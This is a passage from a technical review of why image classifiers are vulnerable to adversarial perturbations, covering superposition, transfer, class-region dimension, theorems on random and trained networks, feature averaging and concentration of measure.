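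To move an input from class $j$ to class $k$, an attacker has to raise the gap between the two scores. After a perturbation $\delta$ the gap is

$$(w_k-w_j)^\top W_e x+(w_k-w_j)^\top W_e\,\delta.$$

The attacker controls only the second term. For a fixed L2 length, it is largest when $\delta$ points in the same direction as the vector it is multiplied by, so the best perturbation is proportional to

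$$W_e^\top(w_k-w_j).$$

Stevinson and colleagues give an example with three classes in two dimensions, whose vectors are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. Suppose each class has one input value and $W_e$ uses the same three vectors. To turn class 1 into class 2, the attacker should change the three input values in the proportions $-1$, $1$ and $-\sqrt2$. The largest change is to the evidence for class 3, which does not affect whether class 1 or class 2 has more evidence. Changing this third value as well makes the attack 1.4 times as effective as it would be if the third vector were perpendicular to the other two.

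In this linear model, the formula for the best perturbation does not contain $x$. Stevinson and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but on this reading the same perturbation is best for every input of class $j$ that the attacker wants to move to class $k$, apart from any clipping of values to their allowed range. Inputs differ only in how large a step they need.

Every linear classifier has this property, so superposition is not what makes the perturbation shared. In a deep network, the Jacobian of the earlier layers takes the place of $W_e$, and it changes from image to image. Overlapping class vectors could contribute to universal perturbations only if those layers respond similarly to pixel changes on different images. The perturbations that Khrulkov and Oseledets computed from early layers suggest that the layers do, at least in part.

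Stevinson and colleagues compared their formula with the perturbations that projected gradient descent found. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions gave 0. The match is less impressive than it looks, because projected gradient descent follows the gradient, and in a linear network the gradient of the gap between two scores is exactly $W_e^\top(w_k-w_j)$, so a linear network without superposition would match its own formula just as well.

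Removing the overlap gives better evidence. When the compressed layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned perpendicular class vectors, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer. With a two-dimensional layer, increasing the number of classes from two to eight lowered robust accuracy from 98.7% to 11.1%. Part of this drop may have another cause, since near-ties between classes are more common when there are more classes.

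### Why some attacks transfer

The same model offers an explanation of transfer. Rotating all of a network's internal vectors by the same rotation $Q$ leaves their overlaps unchanged, and it also leaves the best perturbation unchanged:

$$(QW_e)^\top Q(w_k-w_j)=W_e^\top(w_k-w_j).$$

Two networks should therefore share adversarial examples if they arrange their features in the same way, even if their individual neurons have nothing in common.

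Stevinson and colleagues varied how strongly the inputs were correlated and trained networks from different starting weights. With independent inputs, the networks arranged the classes differently from one another, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the evidence for certain pairs of classes tended to appear together, 33% transferred. When all the classes followed a single circular pattern, in which neighbours often appeared together, the networks learned almost the same arrangement and 98% transferred. The networks being compared had learned from different data, which might affect transfer in other ways, but the result agrees with the mathematics.

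This account is more specific than the one based on shared non-robust features, because two networks could learn the same features and still arrange them differently. If it is correct, transfer should also depend on training. When the researchers took a vision transformer trained on millions of ImageNet pictures and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, the classes were almost equally spaced and their order differed from run to run. Attacks that depend on the arrangement should transfer less well between such networks, and checking this would be a useful test of the account.

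### Overlap in vision transformers

Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They used the class vectors to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect the scores of the other classes. For example, an attack that changed the model's prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

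On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predictions and the effects estimated from pixel gradients was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, the correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. ResNet-50 and MLP-Mixer showed the same trend. Networks without a narrow layer could also show it. In a transformer, stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, reduced the number of dimensions effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

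These correlations show that the side effects of an attack follow the overlaps, but not that the overlaps make a network easier to attack. The accuracies suggest that they do not. The table gives results for the CIFAR-10 transformers under attacks with an L-infinity budget of 2/255.

| Dimensions of the narrow layer | Average overlap of class vectors | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
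| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The average overlap fell to a fifth, but accuracy under attack hardly changed. Of the images that the network classified correctly, the share still classified correctly under attack fell from 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues cite these accuracies to argue that vulnerability is not just due to a lack of capacity, because accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose along with accuracy on clean images. The figures are also evidence against the idea that overlap in the last layer determines how vulnerable an image classifier is. Overlap in earlier layers might matter more, and measuring it would again require a tool such as sparse autoencoders.

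Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. Their artificial task supports the claim that it is sufficient. The claim that it is not necessary fits the earlier results for logistic regression on 3s and 7s, where the model was easy to fool even though it uses only a single direction, which has no other direction to overlap with.

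### How many dimensions a class region has

Salvatore and colleagues set aside individual features and asked how large a set of images a network assigns to each class. For a class $c$ and images with $D$ pixel values between 0 and 1, they study the region

$$\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>0.9\},$$

which contains every image that the network assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence. They call it the network's "perceptual manifold" for that class.

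To sample from the region, they start with an image of uniform random noise and adjust its pixels to raise the probability of the class, stopping when it passes 90%. They then compute the covariance matrix of many such samples and summarise its eigenvalues $\lambda_j$, the variances along its main directions, by the participation ratio:

$$\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

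If the samples vary equally in ten perpendicular directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for real photographs of a class. A second method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs.

CLIP gave similar results. At its full image size of 150,528 values, the regions for descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" had more than 135,000 effective dimensions, and so did the region for a string of random letters. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that a class region fills so much of image space that every image lies close to it, which would explain adversarial examples. Since volume tends to grow exponentially with dimension, they call the mismatch between these regions and human categories "exponential misalignment".

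Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have regions with fewer dimensions. The regions of the most robust networks had about 250, still far more than the set of photographs has. But the two measures were only loosely related. One fairly robust network, with a robust accuracy of 43%, had regions of between 1,397 and 3,016 dimensions, some of which were almost as high-dimensional as those of an ordinary network. Samples from most regions looked like noise, but a few from the smallest regions of the most robust networks were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer.

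### What the dimension measures

A high dimension does not by itself bring a region close to other images. Salvatore and colleagues support the link with a model in which the region is an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions and an average radius of $R$. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\left\{0,\sqrt{\frac d6}-R\right\}^2.$$

For CIFAR-10, a ball with all 3,072 dimensions but a radius near zero gives a squared distance of 512, the same as a single point. A region has to be wide as well as high-dimensional to come close to most images. In the example the researchers chose, with radii between 6 and 30, the reported squared distance falls to about 50. That is still a distance of about 7, or 14 times the usual L2 budget.

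The sampling method raises a larger problem, because the starting images already vary in every dimension. If a network needs only a tiny change to become confident that a noise image shows a cat, the sample is still almost pure noise and its participation ratio is close to the maximum. With $N$ samples of pure noise, the measured ratio would be about

$$\frac{D}{1+D/N}.$$

Salvatore and colleagues collected a million samples, for which the formula gives 3,063, almost the same as the 3,060 they report for the ordinary network. For ImageNet, the formula gives about 131,000, and they report over 130,000 for an ordinary ResNet-50. They also analyzed spatial frequencies and found that samples from ordinary networks resemble white noise.

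The participation ratio would probably be very different if the procedure started from photographs. An imperceptible change would leave the photographs almost the same, so their participation ratio should be near 10. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the procedure from photographs, but only to measure distances, which were slightly shorter than the distances from noise and strongly correlated with them.

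The figure of 3,060 therefore seems to reflect how little the procedure had to change the noise, rather than the shape of the whole region. It is still notable that a small change to almost any noise image can make a network confident in any class. But the second result, that random images lie further from regions with fewer dimensions, is then weak confirmation. Distance and dimension should be linked anyway, because the further the procedure has to move an image, the less the result resembles noise.

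In an earlier study, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) estimated the dimension of each class's region of image space with a method that does not depend on noise. They took a photograph from another class and searched for the target class only within a random flat slice of the space passing through that photograph. In a space of $D$ dimensions, a random slice of $d$ dimensions and a flat region of $r$ dimensions generally meet only if $d+r\geq D$. So if slices start to reach the class reliably at $d^*$ dimensions, its region has about $D-d^*$ dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was above 3,000 for every class.

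This supports the claim that class regions are high-dimensional, although the method's results also depend on how close a region is to the starting image. The underlying theory is based on how large the region appears from that image, and closer regions appear larger.

Fort and colleagues also found correlations in the opposite direction. Wider networks and networks trained on more images had regions of higher dimension, and higher dimension correlated with better accuracy on noisy and corrupted images. Networks trained on random labels, which cannot generalise, had regions of lower dimension. Fort and colleagues did not measure robustness to adversarial attacks, so their results do not contradict the later study. But the results show that a high-dimensional class region is not simply a defect, and that the sign of the correlation depends on which networks and which kind of robustness one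 compares.

### Correlation and cause

Salvatore and colleagues argue that robustness requires low-dimensional class regions. Results from the 18 networks cannot establish this, because none was trained to have such regions. Adversarial training makes a network's predictions change more slowly as the pixels change. This makes the network more robust, and it also means a noise image needs a larger and more structured change before the network classifies it confidently. Slower change could therefore produce both the robustness and the lower dimension, without either causing the other.

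The confidence threshold may inflate the correlation. Robust networks typically assign 60% to 70% confidence to CIFAR-10 test images that they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often assign at least 95%. A 90% threshold therefore includes typical photographs for an ordinary network but only unusually clear ones for a robust network. Setting the threshold relative to each network's usual confidence would remove this difference. Researchers could test whether the relationship is causal by training networks without adversarial examples but with a direct penalty on the dimension of their class regions, and then attacking them.

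Even a causal link would not explain universal perturbations, because neither method of estimating dimension shows whether the shortest paths from different images into a region point in similar directions.

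## Proofs about untrained and trained networks

Networks acquire non-robust features and superposition through training, so an untrained network is a useful comparison. If a tiny change to the input can flip the output of a network with random starting weights, some of the vulnerability comes from the architecture. Random weights also make proofs easier, because mathematicians can calculate how such a network typically behaves.

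### Adversarial examples in random networks

Take a fully connected network with $d$ inputs and a single output $f(x)$, whose sign is the label. Its random weights have the usual starting size, and the input has length $\sqrt d$, so its values are around 1 in size. An untrained network has no right answers to get wrong, so an adversarial example here is just a small change that flips the sign of the output. The usual proof shows that three things are very likely for any fixed input:

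1. The output is around 1 in size.
2. The gradient has a length of around 1.
3. The gradient hardly changes within a distance much greater than 1.

A step of length around 1 along or against the gradient therefore flips the sign. Relative to the input, this step has a size of about

$$\frac{\|\delta\|}{\|x\|}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt d},$$

which is 1.8% for a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.26% for an ImageNet one. A linear function with random weights has all three properties automatically. For a real network the third is the hard one, and the results differ mainly in which networks they prove it for.

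Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, proved the result, up to logarithmic factors, for ReLU networks in which every layer is much narrower than the one before. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that one gradient step is enough when the hidden layer is wider than the input but less than exponentially wide. In their simulations, a step along the gradient flipped all 10,000 samples once the input dimension and the width both exceeded 50. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the proof to any fixed number of layers.

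Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width and allowed almost any activation function (the non-linear step inside each unit). They could do this because their proof needs the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around the input. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, reached the same perturbation size for convolutional networks, again with a single gradient step. Their proof covers smooth variants of the ReLU but not the ReLU itself, and it requires that no layer be much wider than the one before it.

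These results weaken as networks get deeper. In Bartlett and colleagues' theorem, the constant multiplying $1/\sqrt d$ grows exponentially with the number of layers. They also proved that a sufficiently deep random network can compute a nearly constant function, in which case no small change to the input flips the output.

The theorems make no assumption about where the inputs come from, so unlike the theorems about limits on every classifier, they apply even to tasks that some other classifier could solve robustly. Daniely and Schacham consider such tasks the interesting ones, since people evidently solve them without being fooled.

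Trained networks are vulnerable on a similar scale. For CaffeNet, the distance from an ImageNet picture to the decision boundary is about 0.1% of the picture's length. Daniely and Schacham also trained networks of two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones. With every digit scaled to a length of 28, gradient descent found adversarial examples a few units away for most digits. The theory for random weights suggests a distance of around 1.

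Similar distances don't prove a common cause. Bartlett and colleagues did not establish whether trained networks stay as close to linear as random ones. The measurements on image encoders suggest they don't, because the linear prediction failed at changes smaller than one step in pixel value.

### A universal direction without any learning

The gradient depends on the input, so these theorems promise each input its own perturbation. Bubeck and colleagues remark, without writing out the proof, that two-layer ReLU networks also have a direction that works whatever the input is. A short derivation shows why. Their network has $k$ hidden units with random weight vectors $w_\ell$ of length about 1, random signs $a_\ell$ and no biases:

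$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}a_\ell\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_\ell\cdot x).$$

For any number $t$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)=t/2+|t|/2$. Substituting this splits the network into a linear function and a remainder:

$$f(x)=\tfrac12\,u\cdot x+\frac{1}{2\sqrt k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}a_\ell\,|w_\ell\cdot x|,\qquad u=\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}a_\ell w_\ell.$$

The vector $u$ has length about 1 and depends only on the weights. With 3,072 inputs, $x$ has length about 55. A step of length 3 along $u$, about 5% of the input's length, raises the linear part by 1.5. If the network is wide, the step hardly changes the remainder, because the changes in the absolute values have unrelated signs and mostly cancel.

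The output's typical size is $\sqrt{1/2}$, or about 0.71. If the attacker may add or subtract the step for each input, a shift of 1.5 flips about 97% of the labels on average. A fixed vector flips only about half as many if the two labels are balanced. A random step of length 3 shifts the output by only about 0.04 and flips about 2% of the labels. A universal direction can therefore exist in a network that has learned nothing.

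The calculation also shows that the gradient at each input makes an angle of about 45 degrees with $u$. For two perpendicular inputs, a quarter of the hidden units are active on both, and the two gradients are only about 60 degrees apart.

In a matrix of this random network's boundary normals, the first singular vector alone would capture about half of the total squared length. Shared normals are therefore not in themselves evidence that a network has learned shared patterns. For the measurements of boundary normals in CaffeNet, an untrained CaffeNet would have been a more informative baseline than random vectors.

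Universality here also depends on the linear part of the ReLU, whereas ordinary adversarial examples have a more general cause. If the units computed $|t|$ instead, the linear part would vanish, and the gradients at perpendicular inputs would be almost unrelated. The theorem of Montanari and Wu would still apply, so each input would have its own small adversarial perturbation, but the derivation would no longer yield a shared one.

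A random network does not explain everything observed in trained ones. Its universal direction is a sum of random vectors and looks like noise, while the perturbations found on ImageNet networks contain stripes, edges and animal heads. Two networks with independent random weights also have nearly perpendicular universal directions, so a perturbation for one would have almost no effect on the other. Transfer between trained networks must therefore come from something they share, most likely the training data.

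### Why training prefers fragile solutions

Usually many settings of a network's weights fit the same training data, and gradient descent tends to end up at particular ones. Researchers call this tendency its implicit bias. They mostly study it to explain why networks do well on new data, but it can also make networks vulnerable to adversarial examples.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, analysed two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They relied on an earlier theorem by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky. Once such a network $f_\theta$ classifies every training point correctly, its weights $\theta$ move towards a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for solving

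$$\min_\theta\;\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f_\theta(x_i)\geq1\ \text{ for every training point } (x_i,y_i).$$

Training thus favours networks that fit the data with small weights. For a linear classifier this helps robustness, because the smallest weights that meet the constraints also put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training point. In a network with a hidden layer, keeping the weights small can bring the boundary closer to the training points.

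Vardi and colleagues illustrate the conflict with $d$ training points. Point $i$ has the value $\sqrt d$ in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and half of the points are positive. Both of the following networks have one hidden unit per point, and both output exactly $1$ on positive points and $-1$ on negative ones:

- In the first network, unit $j$ has the weight vector $2x_j/d$ and a bias of $-1$. The bias keeps each unit switched off except near its own point. With $d=3{,}072$, flipping a label takes a change of at least $\sqrt d/2$, or about 28.
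- In the second network, unit $j$ has the weight vector $x_j/d$ and no bias. Its weights are smaller, so it is better by the standard that training favours. But every unit is now exactly at its threshold for all the other points, and a slight push switches it on.

An attacker can exploit this in the second network by pushing a positive point slightly towards all 1,536 negative points at once. Each negative point's unit adds only a little, but together they change the output from $1$ to $-1$, and the total push has a length of only $2\sqrt2$, about 2.8. If the attacker also pushes away from the positive points, a single vector of length about 4 works for the entire training set. Subtracting it changes every positive point's output to $-1$, and adding it changes every negative point's output to $1$.

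The general theorem covers $m$ training points of length $\sqrt d$ that are nearly perpendicular to one another. A robust network exists for such data, in which only a change of order $\sqrt d$ can flip a label. Yet every network that gradient flow can converge to is vulnerable to the vector

$$z=\eta\sum_{i=1}^{m}y_i x_i,$$

where $\eta$ is a positive number that sets its length. If both classes have a fair share of the points, a length of order $\sqrt{d/m}$ is enough, so the network becomes more fragile as it fits more points.

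The perturbation is the same for every training point except for its sign, so it is a universal direction in the strict sense. It also depends only on the training data, so the same vector works on every two-layer network that gradient flow could produce from those data, whatever the network's width or starting weights. The theorem thus predicts both universality and transfer, neither of which follows from the theorems about random weights.

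The theorem covers only the training points, and it requires fewer of them than input dimensions. Vardi and colleagues tested the second limit with simulations in up to 1,000 dimensions, using as many as $d^{1.5}$ points. A vector of the same form, with length well below $\sqrt d$, still flipped the predicted class of all the points closest to the network's margin, which made up at least 92% of the training set. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 units made no significant difference. However, the points and their labels were random, so the networks could only memorise them. Vardi and colleagues also trained the networks until the loss was below $10^{-30}$, much further than image classifiers are normally trained.

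### Networks that classify new points correctly

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed the restriction to training points. Their data form $k$ clusters with nearly perpendicular centres $\mu_j$ of length $\sqrt d$, and all points in cluster $j$ share a label $y_j$. The training set needs around $k\ln^2 d$ points so that every cluster is represented, and it may have many more points than there are dimensions.

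Under these conditions, the same implicit bias leads to a network that classifies new points correctly, even if it has far more weights than training points, but is vulnerable to a single perturbation vector. This vector is a multiple of $\sum_j y_j\mu_j$ with a length of order $\sqrt{d/k}$. Subtracting it from positive points and adding it to negative ones flips the network's label for almost every new point.

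Robust solutions exist here as well. A network with one unit per cluster classifies almost all points correctly and withstands changes of up to $\sqrt d/8$. If the clusters are tight, giving each new point the label of its nearest training point is also accurate and robust. The fragility in this setting therefore comes from the training method, not from the data or the number of dimensions. Training favours a network that is sensitive to all $k$ cluster directions at once over one that responds to a single direction near each point.

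The theorem is less alarming for inputs the size of real images. Frei and colleagues assume that the clusters are few and well separated. In one of their examples, the centres are perpendicular and each cluster has a radius of about 1. With 3,072 dimensions, their condition then allows at most nine clusters, and $\sqrt{d/k}$ is about 18, a third of the input's length. With 150,528 dimensions, it allows about 300 clusters, and $\sqrt{d/k}$ falls to about 6% of the input's length. The theorem also leaves a constant factor unspecified and requires $d$ to be sufficiently large. It therefore proves that training can produce a fragile network even when a robust one exists, but it does not predict the imperceptible changes that fool image classifiers.

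### Feature averaging

The theorem shows that the trained network is fragile without describing what its units compute. Min and Vidal conjectured that the units learn averages of the cluster centres. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved this for exactly perpendicular centres, in a network where only the first layer learns. After a limited number of training steps from very small starting weights, the network is close to a multiple of

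$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j\in J_+}\mu_j\cdot x\Big)-\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j\in J_-}\mu_j\cdot x\Big),$$

where $J_+$ and $J_-$ are the positive and negative clusters. Every positive unit has learned the same blend of all the positive centres, and every negative unit the same blend of all the negative ones.

It is easy to calculate what the blend costs. At the centre of a positive cluster, the expression equals $\mu_j\cdot\mu_j=d$, because the other centres are perpendicular and contribute nothing. The vector $\sum_{J_+}\mu_j-\sum_{J_-}\mu_j$ has length $\sqrt{kd}$, so moving a distance $s$ against it lowers the expression by $s\sqrt{kd}$. The sign flips when

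$$s=\frac{d}{\sqrt{kd}}=\sqrt{\frac dk}.$$

Only one of the centres in the blend helps classify the input, but the attacker can use all $k$ of them. If each cluster had its own unit that ignored the other clusters, flipping the label would take a perturbation of order $\sqrt d$.

Ilyas and colleagues found non-robust features in the photographs themselves. In the model of Li and colleagues, by contrast, each cluster centre is a robust feature, and the network creates a fragile feature by adding the centres together.

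If blending is the problem, labels that distinguish the clusters should help. Li and colleagues proved that when gradient descent trains a similar network to classify inputs by cluster, each unit aligns with a single cluster centre. Merging the clusters back into two classes then gives a classifier that withstands changes of order $\sqrt d$, the best possible up to a constant factor. Finer labels alone don't guarantee this, since they also constructed a network that classifies every cluster correctly and is still fragile. Gradient descent doesn't arrive at that network, so its bias leads to robustness when the labels are clusters and fragility when they are the two classes.

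The proof requires conditions that no image data set meets. The number of dimensions must grow at least as fast as $k^{10}$, where $k$ is the number of clusters, so ten clusters would require around ten billion dimensions. These conditions may be much stricter than necessary, because the researchers saw the same averaging in a simulation with ten clusters and 3,072 dimensions.

They also ran a test on photographs from CIFAR-10, merging its ten classes into two groups of five. They trained one ResNet-18 with the two group labels and another with the original ten. The network trained with ten labels had higher robust accuracy at choosing between the two groups. A similar comparison on MNIST, with odd and even digits as the two groups, gave the same result.

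The benefit is limited. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks train with all ten labels and still lose all their accuracy to attacks at the usual perturbation sizes. ImageNet has separate labels for more than a hundred kinds of dog, and networks trained on it are fragile too. A defender of the theory could reply that even a single breed contains many clusters, such as different poses, and that a network still averages over these. One could test this by splitting the classes of one data set more and more finely and checking whether robustness keeps rising.

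The direct evidence for averaging in an image network is also narrow. Li and colleagues took a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10, replaced its final layer with a small two-layer network and trained only the end of the model. The new weights blended the class features when there were two labels but kept them separate when there were ten. This shows that averaging happens when the inputs are well-separated features, but not that it happens in the layers that process pixels.

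### How closely the theorems match real perturbations

Changing the training objective can change the bias. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) studies logistic regression with adversarial training under an L-infinity budget. It proves that gradient descent tends towards the linear classifier with the largest margin under attack, and does so faster than an earlier proof had shown. But a linear classifier has no hidden units to average features or keep them separate, so the result doesn't settle whether adversarial training prevents feature averaging in a network.

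Deep networks also differ from the two-layer models in the shape of their decision boundaries. In both theorems about clusters, the trained network is about as fragile as a linear classifier that adds up all the cluster centres, and flat boundaries explain its universal direction without any curvature. In LeNet, by contrast, shared curvature gave better universal perturbations than shared normals did. The two-class theorems also need the attacker to choose a sign for each input, whereas the perturbations found on ImageNet work with one fixed sign.

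If the theorems applied directly to pixels, the universal perturbation for two classes of photographs would be a sum of training pictures, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other. This sum would look like a smooth blur, because fine details fall in different places in different pictures and cancel. Real universal perturbations have stripes and edges instead. The prediction also doesn't fit the finding that photographs differ little along the curved directions that images share.

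The mechanism might still operate further inside a network, on features such as edges and textures that the early layers have extracted. If so, a universal perturbation should change a hidden layer's activations in roughly the direction of the signed sum of that layer's class averages. Researchers could check this layer by layer in an ordinary image classifier and compare the results with those from an untrained copy of the same network.

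## Theorems on whether robustness is possible

The proofs about feature averaging cover cases where training produces a fragile network even though a robust classifier exists. Other theorems apply to every possible classifier. The best known of these rely on concentration of measure, which can put an error close to nearly every input even when errors are rare.

### A sphere in 3,072 dimensions

Spread points evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 picture, and suppose that a classifier gets 1% of them wrong. The errors could lie anywhere. A classical result, the isoperimetric inequality, shows that they are hardest to reach when they form a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. It is therefore enough to work out the distances for a cap:

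1. Any single coordinate of a random point is close to normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{3{,}072}$, or 0.018.
2. A cap with a probability of 1% begins 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of about 0.042.
3. Half of all points lie on the cap's side of the equator, so they are within 0.042 of an error.

By the same reasoning, 99% of points lie within 0.084. Two random points are about 1.41 apart, so these distances are small. But in three dimensions, half of the sphere lies more than 1.37 from such a cap, measured along the surface.

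CIFAR-10 images lie at an L2 distance of about 14 from the average image. Scaled from a sphere of radius 1 to one of radius 14, a distance of 0.042 becomes 0.59, close to the usual L2 perturbation budget of 0.5. The argument would explain adversarial examples fairly well if photographs were spread evenly over a sphere.

### Four assumptions about the data

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved the result for data spread evenly over spheres. They trained networks to tell a sphere of radius 1 from one of radius 1.3 in 500 dimensions. One network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, but an attack that moved points only along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. For an error rate of one in ten million, the largest possible average distance to an error is about 0.23, so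 the network could not have done much better without removing its errors altogether.

Robustness is still possible under this theorem. A classifier with its boundary halfway between the two spheres makes no errors and withstands any change shorter than 0.15, and a simpler network learned a perfect solution from enough data. But the theorem implies that greater robustness requires a much lower error rate. On the sphere in 3,072 dimensions, doubling the distance from 0.042 to 0.084 requires cutting the error rate from 1% to less than two in a million.

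Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that images come from a smooth generator, which turns a list of normally distributed random numbers into a picture and changes the picture only a little when the numbers change a little. If the generator stretches distances by at most a factor $L$ and no class has more than half of the images, a change of length $2L$ can alter the label of at least 83% of them. Any change of label counts, so the theorem covers even a classifier that makes no errors. It would also cover a person, and Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision resists small changes, natural images cannot come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional.

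They also estimated the limit for CIFAR-10, using a generator that takes 100 random numbers as input. For any classifier, perturbations of at most 10% of an image's length can change the label of at least a quarter of the generated images. An adversarially trained network reached that failure rate at 0.2%, and an ordinary one at 0.02%. The theorem therefore does not rule out a classifier about 50 times as robust as the adversarially trained one.

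*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument to any space in which measure concentrates. For example, if data consist of $n$ independent components, an attacker needs to change only on the order of $\sqrt n$ of them. With 3,072 components, that is about 55 (1.8%) times a constant. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an attacker can find such changes in polynomial time, so the difficulty of the search offers no lasting protection. The $\sqrt n$ figure assumes independent components, however, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent.

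Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, allowed data of any shape within the cube of possible images, provided no class is packed too densely. Let $U$ be the highest density of a class, relative to an even spread over the whole cube. If the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to that class, then at least a share

$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

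of its images are either misclassified or have an adversarial example within an L2 distance of $\epsilon$. If the images filled the cube evenly, $U$ would be 1, and at least 93% of them would be vulnerable at a budget of 0.5. But suppose the images of a class fill a smaller cube, in which every colour value keeps to half of its range. Then $U$ is $2^{3072}$, and the theorem guarantees nothing for budgets below about 18, a third of the large cube's diagonal. At the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255, it guarantees nothing even when $U$ is 1.

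### Why concentration does not predict universal perturbations

Suppose again that the errors on the sphere form a cap. Moving every point a distance of 0.084 towards the centre of the cap puts 99% of the points inside it, so a single direction causes errors on nearly all inputs.

A second classifier could also err on 1% of the sphere, but with the errors scattered in a vast number of tiny patches. At least half of the points would still be within 0.042 of an error, and most would be closer to one than with the first classifier. But the nearest patch lies in a different direction from each point. If the patches are evenly scattered, about 1% of points land on one after any fixed push, the same share as without a push. The theorem holds for both classifiers, but only the first has a universal perturbation. The first is also more robust against input-specific perturbations.

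Fawzi and colleagues give a similar example in the space of the generator's random numbers. Two classes alternate like the squares of a checkerboard, with sides of length 1. In 100 dimensions, a step of 0.05, chosen separately for each point, can change the label of at least 99.4% of points. No single step shorter than 0.5 changes half of the labels when applied to every point, because it moves many points across an even number of boundaries and back into their own class. If one flat boundary divides the same points in half instead, a step of 0.05 changes only 4% of labels, but the best direction is the same for every point, apart from its sign.

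Their paper proves that if two classifiers rarely disagree, most inputs have a small perturbation that fools both, though different inputs may need different perturbations.

### How concentrated are real images?

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, tested the assumption on real data. They searched for a set that contains a given share of the images and has as few others as possible within the perturbation budget. If every set containing that share had most images within the budget, no classifier with that error rate could be robust. For CIFAR-10, they drew boxes around dense clusters of images and treated everything outside the boxes as the error set. One such set contained 5.9% of the test images, and only 18.1% were either in the set or within 8/255 of it.

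The comparison is fairer when the error set is about as large as the clean error of the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, when the error set contained 14.2% of images, 29.2% were in it or within reach of it, while that network failed on 53.0% under attack. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, the total within reach was 8.3%, and the corresponding network failed on 10.7% under attack. Concentration could therefore account for most of the remaining vulnerability on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10.

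Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) further weakened the case for concentration with a better search for error sets in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*. They looked for sets on one side of a flat boundary, which raised the estimate of the robust accuracy that concentration allows on CIFAR-10 from about 82% to above 93%.

A classifier could in principle have one of these sets as its error set, but no sensible classifier would, because the set that is hardest to reach tends to lie far from any class boundary, among images that are easy to classify. In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) therefore required the error set to contain ambiguous images, identified from the labels that many people had given to each CIFAR-10 image. For classifiers with a clean error of at least 8%, this lowered the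 estimated limit on robustness from 90% to 82%. The best network at the time reached 66%.

Zhang and Evans's estimate of 82% comes from the best set their search found. A better set would raise it, as happened in the earlier study, so the estimate doesn't support their description of 82% as about the most one can hope for. The measurements do show that concentration doesn't account for the gap between 66% and 82%.

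The number of dimensions matters less than the argument on the sphere suggests. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* proves that enlarging MNIST digits by copying pixels does not change the limit on robustness relative to the length of the image. In its experiments, classifiers for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, were far more vulnerable than classifiers for digits enlarged to 3,136 values, with or without adversarial training. The paper attributes the difference to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 images, which lowers $U$.
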